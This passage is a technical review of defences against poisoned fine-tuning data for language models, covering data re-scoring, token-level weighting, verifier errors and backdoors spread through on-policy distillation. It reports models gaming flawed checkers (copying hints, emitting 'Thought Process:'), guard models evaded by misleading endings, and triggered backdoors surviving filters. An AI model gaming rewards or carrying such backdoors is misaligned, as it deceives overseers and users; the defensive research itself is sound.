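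| Treatment of the data | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 3.76 |
| 20% dropped at random | 0.36 | 3.75 |
| Reweighted only | 0.38 | 3.75 |
| Lowest 20% dropped | 0.21 | 3.83 |
| Lowest 20% dropped, rest reweighted | 0.20 | 3.90 |

Dropping examples was far more effective than reweighting them, which did no better than random deletion. The researchers added a hard cut because, they argued, small contributions from harmful examples can add up over many training steps. The weighting formula may also explain why reweighting did poorly. The weights add up to 1 over 5,000 examples, so each is close to zero, and the published formula takes their exponentials, which are all close to 1. If the researchers applied the formula as written, training treated almost every example alike, and the result is weak evidence about reweighting in general.

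The method depended mainly on the trusted examples. It still reduced harm to 0.22 without the harmful set, but harm was 0.44 without the trusted set, about the same as with no defence. When the researchers replaced the 50 trusted examples with general safety data, harm rose to 0.54. The method seems to work mainly by removing whatever doesn't resemble the task. That suits harmful requests hidden among ordinary instructions, but it may miss wrong gardening advice, which would look very much like the retailer's genuine data.

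Better evidence for reweighting comes from Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*. Their weights come from the safety-trained model that is being tuned, so no separate guard model is needed. For a request *x* with a supplied answer *y*, they compare the probability of that answer with the probability of a stock refusal *y_r*:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

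The sum runs over the examples in one training batch, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A safety-trained model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so a harmful example gets a low score. If a batch has three honest examples with a score of 2 and a harmful one with a score of −1, and τ is 1, each honest example gets 32.8% of the weight and the harmful one gets 1.6%. Ordinary training would give each example 25%.

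The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so each one reflects only how an example scores relative to the others. An entirely harmful batch would therefore still have its full effect. As written, the formula also favours short answers, since an answer becomes less probable with every added token.

The model that scores the examples also changes during training, because it is the model being trained. If harmful examples begin to weaken its refusals, they count more in the next batch. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this risk with two kinds of extra safety training beforehand. One makes the model's loss on harmful answers hard to lower in a small step, so that harmful examples initially change the model's weights very little. The other trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful tuning.

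The following results, in percent, show what each part contributed when they tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful:

| Defence | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| First kind of safety training | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| With weights added | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| With the second kind of safety training added | 1.2 | 15.1 |

The weights removed about two-thirds of the remaining harm but lowered accuracy by two points. As the poison rate rose from zero to 25%, the whole method kept harmful-response rates between 1.0% and 1.3%, while the rate for undefended models rose from 2.1% to 27.9%.

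Re-scoring was much less effective when the honest data consisted of general instructions, with the share of harmful responses falling only from 39.5% to 24.2%. General instructions are more varied than mathematics problems and may be harder to tell apart from harmful requests. That experiment also used a hundred passes through the data instead of twenty, and only one random seed.

A fixed reference avoids relying on a judge that changes. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) records the released model's own answers to a set of harmful requests before tuning starts. An update that makes those answers less likely is weakening safety. The method also rewrites each request to remove the harmful intent and checks whether the same answer becomes more likely for the rewritten request, which would be a sign of needless refusal.

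### Weighting parts of an answer

A single answer can contain both useful and harmful text. The token-level method in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, called STAR-DSS, handles this by running the guard model on unfinished answers. It divides each answer into chunks, usually of five tokens. After each chunk, the guard model processes the request and the answer so far, and the method compares the model's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe":

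$$s_k = \sigma(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here σ is the logistic function again. If the raw score for "safe" is higher by 3, then *s_k* is 0.95. Every token in chunk *k* gets that value, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \sum_{t \in \text{chunk } k} \Big[ -s_k \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1 - s_k)\,\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)_t \Big]$$

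where the KL term compares the two models' predictions for token *t*. Where the answer looks safe, the model imitates it as in ordinary supervised tuning. Where it looks unsafe, imitation nearly stops and the KL penalty holds the model close to the reference model.

In this invented example, an answer about aphids on lettuce from one of the garden retailer's resellers has four parts of equal length. Each part counts as one chunk, and λ is 0.5, the study's usual setting.

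| Part of the answer | Safety score | Weight on imitation | Weight on the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to recognise aphids | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Washing them off with soapy water | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Using a banned pesticide just before picking | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| A reminder to wear gloves and obey the law | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The last part scores lower than the first two because the score covers the whole answer up to that point. A filter that used only the finished answer's score of 0.70 would probably keep all of it. The part about the banned pesticide accounts for less than 4% of the total imitation weight here, compared with a quarter in ordinary training. The KL penalty has no effect at the first step because the two models are still identical. It takes effect once other examples have moved the tuned model away from the reference model on text like this.

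When all the training examples were harmful, STAR-DSS left Llama-3.2-1B with a safety score of 89%, close to the original 90% and ten points above filtering with the same guard model. It also depended much less than filtering on the choice of guard model. Its score stayed between 86% and 90% across four guard models, including the Llama Guard model that missed 18% of the examples. With the misleading ending that had reduced filtering's score to 15%, STAR-DSS scored 85%. The ending raises the guard model's score only near the end of the answer, after most of the harmful text has received a low weight.

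STAR-DSS also did better than a defence with a fixed rule about where harm appears, which restricts changes mainly to the first five tokens of every answer. That defence scored 52% on the same harmful dataset. When the harmful answers opened with a polite refusal, it scored 1%, compared with 92% for STAR-DSS.

On the mathematics set with 5% harmful examples, STAR-DSS gave a safety score of 95% and accuracy of 36.4%, compared with 4% and 33.0% for ordinary tuning. Tuning barely changed general knowledge. For example, Llama-3.2-1B scored 47.5% on MMLU before tuning and 47.3% after STAR-DSS on the harmful dataset.

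Llama-3.1-8B's safety score rose suspiciously, from 74% before tuning to 86%, after training on only harmful examples with STAR-DSS. The model may have become more inclined to refuse in general. The study measured ability with multiple-choice tests and mathematics problems, which would not reveal needless refusals of questions that only sound alarming.

Scoring time depends on the chunk size. With eight A40 GPUs and the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, scoring 100 mathematics answers took 0.25 minutes with five-token chunks and 1.2 minutes with one-token chunks. The retailer's 40,000 answers would therefore take between 100 minutes and eight hours. The smaller chunks raised the safety score against the misleading ending from 83% to 87%. A stronger KL penalty doesn't always help. In the mathematics set, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the safety score from 95% to 82%.

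The study also gives an upper limit on how harmful the tuned model can become:

$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \le \text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}} + \delta$$

Harm is the probability of a harmful response, ε_KL is the average KL divergence between the two models over whole responses, and δ is the guard model's miss rate on the chunk it misses most often. The second term comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence.

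Pinsker's inequality already covers every harmful response, including those the guard model would miss, so the bound needs only its first two terms, and adding δ just loosens it. Without δ, the bound holds for any model that stays close to its reference model, however the developer trained it. A small drift also makes the bound useless. A drift of 0.001 per token over a 500-token response gives ε_KL = 0.5, which makes the second term 1 and allows every response to be harmful. The evidence for STAR-DSS therefore comes from the experiments.

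Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, take a different approach to scoring tokens. Their method, TOSS, uses no guard model. It tunes one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on good examples of the task, then compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each token of the training data:

$$S(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{harmful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

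If the harmful copy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the task copy gives it 0.05, the token scores 2.3. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, it would score −1.4. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and leaves the highest-scoring 10% out of the loss, but keeps them in the text as context for later tokens.

They compared this with simpler rules. Ignoring the first five tokens of every answer made the model safer but less useful, because those tokens also carry information about the task. Ignoring the same share of tokens in every answer worked less well than ranking the tokens from all answers together, because harmful answers contain far more tokens worth ignoring. Dropping whole examples by their average score was much worse than dropping individual tokens. Both copies were necessary. Using only the harmful copy made the model less useful, and using only the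 task copy improved safety only slightly.

GPT-4o compared each response with one from a model tuned in the ordinary way on the same data, so a 50% win rate would mean no difference. The data had 90,000 general instructions and 22,000 harmful examples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o preferred the TOSS model's response to 87.5% of harmful requests and 68.4% of ordinary ones. SEAL, an earlier method that drops whole examples, got 68.8% and 57.4%. An extended version of TOSS, which repeatedly retrains the harmful copy on the most suspicious examples, raised the win rate on harmful requests to 93.8%.

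Win rates don't measure how many responses were harmful. If both models comply with a harmful request, the slightly less explicit response can still win. TOSS also ignored only 10% of the tokens when about 20% of the examples were harmful, so the model probably still trained on many harmful tokens unless the harmful answers were much shorter than the rest.

### Safety and accuracy with and without re-scoring

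The safety column in the next table gives the percentage of responses judged harmful, except in entries labeled with another measure. The value before each arrow is from ordinary fine-tuning, and the value after it is from fine-tuning with the method on the same poisoned data.

| Method | Study | Model and poison | Safety | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard-model filter | *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* | Llama-3.2-1B, 5% harmful answers among mathematics | 96 → 45 | Accuracy 33.0% → 34.7% |
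| STAR-DSS | *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* | The same | 96 → 5 | Accuracy 33.0% → 36.4% |
| Matched guard-model filter | Ham and colleagues | Llama3-8B, 50% harmful answers among mathematics | 71 → 2 | Accuracy 37.1% → 38.1% |
| Refusal teacher | Ham and colleagues | The same | 71 → 1 | Accuracy 37.1% → 44.8% |
| Rewriting | Halloran and Bhatt | Llama-3.1-8B, 2% harmful answers | 72 → 33 | Not measured on the poisoned data |
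| Push-pull weights and dropping | *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* | Llama-3.1-8B, 10% harmful answers among general instructions | Harm score 0.43 → 0.20 | Helpfulness 3.76 → 3.90 out of 5 |
| Antibody | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 20% harmful answers among mathematics | 24 → 1 | Accuracy 10.9% → 15.1% |
| TOSS | Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, about 20% harmful answers among general instructions | Preferred on 87.5% of harmful requests | Preferred on 68.4% of ordinary requests |

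The most reliable comparisons are between methods in the same study, such as STAR-DSS and filtering with the same guard model. The refusal teacher and Antibody have similar figures, but these are hard to compare because the studies used different models, poison rates and training lengths, even though both used BeaverTails requests and its moderation model. The table also overstates what re-scoring alone achieved for these two methods, because the refusal teacher starts from a base model and Antibody adds safety training beforehand. The TOSS win rates and the push-pull harm scores can't be converted into harmful-response rates.

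All of these experiments used harmful answers to harmful requests, which lower safety much more than task accuracy. They show that re-scoring can undo most of that damage without making the model worse at its task, but not whether it can protect task accuracy from wrong answers. A guard model or the refusal teacher would normally pass a mistaken sum. Antibody and TOSS might give some wrong answers less weight, because a model that can do the task assigns them low probability, but neither study tested this. The closest evidence comes from preference data, where Shi and colleagues made reward models slightly better at judging both safety and chat by removing the pairs that scored lowest for safety.

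## When the trusted model is mistaken or compromised

With re-scoring, the developer trusts the model that scores the labels instead of the people who wrote them. If the scoring model is wrong about an example, the tuned model learns the mistake. If an attacker controls the scoring model, the attacker decides what the tuned model learns, even if the people who wrote the labels were honest.

### Safe but false

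Suppose one of the garden retailer's resellers writes that adding lime makes soil more acidic. Lime makes it less acidic, so a customer who follows this advice will probably kill their blueberries. But the sentence is polite and harmless, so a guard model would probably give it a high safety score, and re-scoring would leave it almost untouched. A better guard model wouldn't help, because the answer is safe, so the retailer needs another scorer that checks claims about soil.

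*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of the programs and models that assign rewards in reinforcement learning, and separates errors of judgement from wrong criteria. In one of these studies, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a judge to grade medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge prevented this growth but couldn't make up for a bad list. Judges who ignored the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

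A task judge also has to be quite accurate. In experiments by Yan and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Judges have the most trouble with hard problems, where the retailer would most want help. A checker that Zhou and colleagues tested without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. It caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% from a strong one, so an attacker could probably get more false answers past it by using a strong model to write them.

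### Reward models that disagree about the same data

Developers train reward models to judge answers in general, including their safety, so these models seem suited to scoring fine-tuning data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tested five open reward models by using each to score a set of medical questions and answers. For each reward model, they fine-tuned Llama-3 on the 4,000 examples with the highest scores and, separately, on the 4,000 with the lowest. The high-scoring examples produced the safer model in all five cases. But the examples in each group differed from one reward model to another, and so did the safety of the resulting models, so a developer who picked one reward model couldn't have known how safe the result would be.

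They also had a language model rewrite the answers in three datasets as itemised lists, without changing the meaning. This usually made the tuned models safer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3 answered after tuning on each version, and the percentage of rewritten answers that the reward models scored lower than the originals.

| Dataset | Harmful responses, original → rewritten | The same, with disguised requests | Rewritten answers marked down by four reward models | Marked down by InternLM2 |
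|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15.3 → 4.5 | 95.8 → 70.3 | 59 to 86 | 8 |
| Python code | 4.3 → 2.7 | 73.4 → 36.7 | 61 to 92 | 3 |
| Science and mathematics | 3.7 → 1.5 | 57.3 → 32.2 | 40 to 62 | 50 |

On medicine and code, four of the five reward models scored the more damaging version higher. InternLM2 got both datasets right, although it had the lowest score of the five on RewardBench, the usual test for such models. Li and colleagues suspect that the other four are overfitted to RewardBench, but they didn't check.

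Their experiment shows that a reward model's score for an answer is a poor guide to what training on that answer will do. They conclude that reward models fail to recognise what people prefer, but they didn't ask people which version they liked. Features that a quality score might ignore or even penalise can matter a lot. Answers in another of their datasets often contained phrases such as "as an AI". When they removed these from a rewritten version of the data, Llama-3's harmful-response rate after tuning rose from 3.1% to 39.3%, while Qwen2's rose only from 4.3% to 5.8%. All of this data was harmless, so the study doesn't measure how well reward models find poison.

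### Why random errors do less harm

How much a scorer's errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Take a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0. It wrongly accepts a share ρ₊ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ₋ of correct ones. If *r\** is the reward that an answer deserves and these errors are otherwise random, the average reward it receives is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

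Suppose the trusted model rewards wrong answers at a rate of ρ₊ = 0.1 and fails to reward correct ones at a rate of ρ₋ = 0.2. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.1. Training subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the 0.1 common to both. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to *J* = 0.7, just as a judge's errors shrink the measured difference between two models. Training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

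Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv's team reversed 30%, which the formula doesn't predict. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when training time is fixed or a KL penalty limits how far the model can change.

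A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, so a model that can produce that feature can earn rewards without being right. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the accepted feature was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit an error that gave the reward only half the time. The damage depended on how much the feature raised the reward and how often the model already used it. Language models used as judges have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against one such judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

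An attacker's false labels are unlikely to be random, so an average error rate is a poor description of them. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes. Accuracy across five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction based on error rates failed even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates, and the only remedy that worked was checking the references again.

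### When a weak checker is still useful

A poor checker can help if the developer doesn't let it decide alone. Liao and colleagues, also in Gupta and Joshi's collection, trained models without reference answers. Each model answered each question several times, and its most common answer became the label. They added a checker so weak that only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra votes beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, while discarding unapproved answers made training worse.

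In this invented example, a model gives eight answers to a question. Four are 42, which is correct, two are 40, and the others are 17 and 93. The checker approves one of the 42s and both 40s. If only approved answers count, 40 wins by two to one. If approved answers count double and the rest count once, 42 wins by five to four. With double counting, a weak checker can change the result of a close vote but can't overturn a large majority.

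Dropping examples did better than weighting them in the push-pull experiment, perhaps because its scorer was more reliable, but the evidence against weighting was weak. Soft weights seem better suited to wrong answers, which a correct majority can outvote, than to suspected backdoors. A few dozen backdoor examples can succeed among any number of good ones, so lowering their weight slightly may achieve little.

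### Two fixes that remove the same number of errors

A developer who finds errors in a checker may not be able to fix them all. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show why counting errors is a bad way to choose which to fix. They trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right product and two wrong answers, one shared by all 64 problems and one specific to that problem. One fix stopped the checker from accepting the shared answer, and the other removed the same number of errors by stopping it from accepting all the problem-specific ones.

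At the learning rate a developer would probably pick based on the checker's rewards, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the scattered errors. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap grew to 38 points, and removing the shared error gave better accuracy in nine of ten runs. The average reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the developer could not have worked out which fix was better from anything visible during training.

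This happens because all 64 problems adjust the same weights. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and when the checker rejects it, it becomes less likely on all of them. Training therefore reinforces an error that the checker accepts on every problem, but tends to suppress one that it accepts on only a few. When each problem had its own parameters, the gap was only six points, so sharing weights explains most of the 38-point gap but perhaps only two of the eight points at the lower learning rate.

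The network is far smaller than any language model, and the researchers planted the errors themselves. Still, the result suggests that the retailer should worry more about a scorer that accepts the same false claim in answers about every plant than about one that makes a different mistake for each plant.

### Correcting the reward with audited answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that finding wrongly accepted answers takes information from outside the checker. Two training runs can have the same questions, checker, starting model and random choices, even if every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training records are identical, and any alarm computed from them must go off in both runs or in neither. To tell the runs apart, someone has to look at the answers or know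 something about the task that the checker doesn't test.

Their correction uses audits, in which someone determines whether an accepted answer is correct. Let *p_G* be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and *p_H* the probability that it gives a wrong one that the checker accepts. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the model earns a reward with probability *p* = *p_G* + *p_H*. Ordinary training follows the gradient *g* = ∇*p*, which increases *p* regardless of whether the gain comes from *p_G* or *p_H*.

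The audits provide an estimate of *h* = ∇*p_H*, the direction that makes accepted errors more common. Subtracting *h* from the update would reduce those errors, but correct answers depend on the same weights and might become rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of *h* that points along *g*:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g, \qquad \text{update} = g - \lambda\, h_\perp$$

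where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because *h*⊥ is at right angles to *g*, subtracting it doesn't change how fast *p* rises, at least for a very small step. Since *p* is the sum of *p_G* and *p_H*, whatever the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

Take an invented model with two weights, where ∇*p_G* = (3, −1) and *h* = (1, 1). Then *g* = (4, 0) and *h*⊥ = (0, 1). With λ = 6, the update is (4, −6). Multiplying each update by the gradients gives the rates of change, in arbitrary units:

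| Update | Correct answers | Accepted errors | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, (4, 0) | +12 | +4 | +16 |
| Subtracting 6*h*, (−2, −6) | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Subtracting 6*h*⊥, (4, −6) | +18 | −2 | +16 |

Subtracting *h* directly removes errors fastest, but the model stops improving. The projected correction can reduce errors while speeding up the learning of correct answers, but accepted errors fall only if λ‖*h*⊥‖² is greater than *g*ᵀ*h*, which here means that λ must exceed 4.

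The developer doesn't need to audit everything. If answer *i* has a known probability *q_i* of being chosen for an audit, an estimate from *n* generated answers is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{audited errors}} \frac{1}{q_i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

When an answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, an error found in it counts as four, because on average three errors go unseen for each one found. This estimate is correct on average, but it becomes noisy when the chances of an audit are small, and that guarantee doesn't cover accepted answers that have no chance of being audited.

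They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a task of replacing six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last pair, and each prompt included a hint that was right about the last pair and wrong about the rest. Ordinary training raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2% because the model learned to copy the hint. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2%. Training used 20 rounds of 16 answers, so auditing a quarter would take about 80 audits at most.

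This is an impressive result for so few audits, but the wrong answers were extremely common and the audits were always right. A backdoor that appears in one prompt in a thousand would rarely turn up in 80 audits. The correction also assumes that checkers never reject correct answers, but many real ones do. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based mathematics checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, the opposite of the errors the correction is designed to handle.

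### A teacher with a backdoor

On-policy distillation relies on the trusted model more than any method described so far. The model being tuned, called the student, writes an answer to each prompt, and a trusted teacher model scores every token by how much more or less likely the teacher would have been to choose it:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

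If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 1.1 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is −2.3. The method uses no supplied answers that could be poisoned, and developers have begun to use it to teach refusals.

In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They trained students that had no backdoor on 1,000 ordinary prompts plus 10 to 100 containing the trigger, all without answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 models after eight passes, in percent, averaged over five sets of harmful requests.

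| Teacher → student | Attack success at 1% poison | 3% | 5% | 10% | Harmful responses without the trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 2.4 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 33.0 → 2.3 to 4.9 |
| 7B → 7B | 1.4 | 49.7 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 16.5 → 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 3B → 1.5B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 98.4 | 26.0 → 0.4 to 1.9 |
| 7B → 3B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 52.3 | 33.0 → 0.0 to 0.5 |

The abstract's figure of up to 70% success at 3% poison comes from a teacher and student of the same size, the best case for the attacker. A smaller student needed more poison or longer training. An attack that fails early in training can still succeed later. With only ten triggered prompts, success in the 3B pair rose from near zero after eight passes to about 67% after sixteen. Every student became much safer on ordinary requests, so a developer who tested only those would think the distillation had worked very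 well.

Luo and colleagues propose Lazy Defense, which caps *r_t* at a fixed size in both directions so that no single token changes the student much. In the 3B pair at 3% poison, it lowered attack success after eight passes from 66.1% to 14.0%, although part of the drop came from scoring only the token the student chose instead of its 16 most likely ones. After twelve passes, attack success had risen to 47.7%. At 5% poison and twelve passes, the cap made no difference. The cap delays the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop training.

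Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, got stronger effects with less poison. When 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger, an uncommon word placed naturally in the sentence, attack success was between 31.7% and 71.7% across four teacher-student pairs. The teacher was larger than the student in three pairs, so a difference in size is poor protection. At 2%, success reached 89.2% when both models were Llama-3.2-3B. Ordinary distillation, in which the student learns from fixed answers, gave success rates between 53.3% and 61.7% with the same teacher.

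Fu and colleagues then deleted all of the student's harmful answers before the teacher could score them, and the backdoor still spread. The teacher's probabilities differ slightly between prompts with and without the trigger, even on harmless text, and the student learns that difference. When they removed the difference by averaging, the student behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. A guard model that reads the student's answers therefore can't stop this attack.

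Their own defence replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and has the teacher score the answer under both versions. If the teacher's predictions differ by more than a small threshold, the student learns from the predictions for the rewritten prompt. Attack success fell from 89.2% to 15.0%, and harmful responses without the trigger fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. An older defence that deletes odd words from the input reduced attack success to 30.8%. Both defences depend on the trigger being an unusual word. They would probably miss a common name like the one in the homeopathic-learning experiments, or a backdoor in which the task itself is the trigger.

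A poisoned reference model may cause similar trouble in re-scoring. For example, the KL penalty in STAR-DSS could preserve a backdoor that the reference model already has. Nobody has tested STAR-DSS with a poisoned reference model.

### Checks to run before trusting a scorer

Before using a scorer, the retailer should find out who trained it, on whose data, and whether the downloaded copy matches the published one, because the tests below would probably miss a backdoor. The scorer also shouldn't come from anyone in the access table. A larger model wrote 4,000 of the retailer's answers, and using that model as the scorer would let its maker influence both the answers and their scores.

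The retailer can measure the scorer's error rates on its own data by planting mistakes. Its horticulturist could take 200 answers known to be correct and make a false copy of each, with a changed dose or the wrong plant. If the scorer rejects 70% of the false copies and 10% of the originals, *J* is 0.6. The retailer should look at each error rate separately and by subject, since an average could hide a scorer that is accurate on vegetables but not on pesticides. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the tuned model's own answers at the start and end of training, because a scorer's errors can change as the model changes. They also recommend trying to fool the scorer, which could be as simple as submitting an empty answer.

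Agreement with an independent judge is useful only if the judge really is independent. Kohli, another of Gupta and Joshi's sources, found that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Under a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *c* are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

votes, so a correlation of about 0.44 would be enough to reduce nine to two. Raw agreement can also mislead. Two judges that each flag a random 5% of answers agree 90.5% of the time without knowing anything. The retailer should check how often they flag the same answers and send the disagreements to a person.

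People should also check a random sample of the answers that the scorer accepted. If 300 are all correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of 40,000 answers is still 400, far more than enough to plant a backdoor. If 50 poisoned answers got through, a random sample of 300 would include at least one only 31% of the time. Sampling each supplier separately works much better. If all 50 came from one annotator's 500 answers, checking 30 from that annotator would find at least one about 96% of the time, if the checker recognises it. Checking 30 from each of the twelve annotators and four resellers takes 480 checks.

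## Limiting and finding the damage from poison that gets through

If a few poisoned examples get past all these checks and into the training set, the garden retailer can still choose a training method that protects refusals without judging individual examples. It can also test and repair the model afterwards.

### Replaying what the model already knew

The oldest remedy is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples to an instruction dataset, about 3% of the total, made LLaMA models much safer with little loss of ability. Adding many more made the models refuse harmless requests. The dataset contained no poison, so none of its other examples contradicted the refusals.

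Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tried the same remedy on poisoned data. They compared it with methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on a new task without erasing an old one. Here the old task is refusing. One method, dark experience replay (DER), stores some harmful requests together with *z*, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. It then minimises

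$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where *f_θ(x)* stands for the tuned model's scores on a stored request and λ sets the strength of the second term. The model has to keep its whole pattern of preferences among words, not just the wording of one refusal. Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no safety data. It keeps the model's internal representations of the new training data close to what they were before tuning. Lisa, an earlier defence, alternates between task data and safety data and restrains how far the weights move.

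The model was a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful answers. Methods that use safety data had 250 safety examples. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Harmful-response rate, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Harmful-response rate, film reviews | Accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-tuned control | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 |
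| Poisoned, no defence | 76.7 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 94.5 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 5.8 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 94.7 |
| DER | 2.3 | 20.8 | 5.9 | 94.3 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 95.1 |

Clean mathematics data alone had raised the harmful-response rate to 66.0%, so on that task the defences mostly repaired damage that the poison hadn't caused. On film reviews, nearly all the damage came from the poison. Plain mixing removed most of the harm on both tasks and lowered accuracy by at most a point. DER reduced harm slightly more, and on mathematics it kept the harmful-response rate low even with only 50 stored examples (3.5%) or with 30% poison (4.8%).

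LwF looks just as good in the table, but at 20% poison its harmful-response rate on mathematics jumped to 55.6%. Its rates at 10% poison on mathematics, film reviews and code exactly match its main results on clean data. That may be a copying error, in which case LwF could already fail at 10%.

Using safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which neither column shows. After tuning on the poisoned mathematics set, the model refused 14.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests with DER and 18.0% with Lisa, compared with 1.3% without a defence. An undefended model that complies with nearly everything will rarely refuse harmless requests, and Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the model before tuning, so it isn't clear how many of these refusals are new.

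### Holding a few words in place

Because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, a defence might need to protect only a few words. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base version on harmful questions and picked out the 50 tokens that safety training had made more likely by the largest margin, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of random tokens made almost no difference.

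Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty that compares the tuned model with the reference model on those 50 tokens only, so the rest of the vocabulary is free to change. After tuning on news-classification data with 10% harmful answers, the model gave harmful responses to 13.5% of requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, compared with 95.0% without a defence and 8.0% for the clean-tuned control. Accuracy was 89.1% with PACT, 89.9% without a defence and 90.9% for the control. On mathematics, the harmful-response rate with PACT was higher, at 29.5%.

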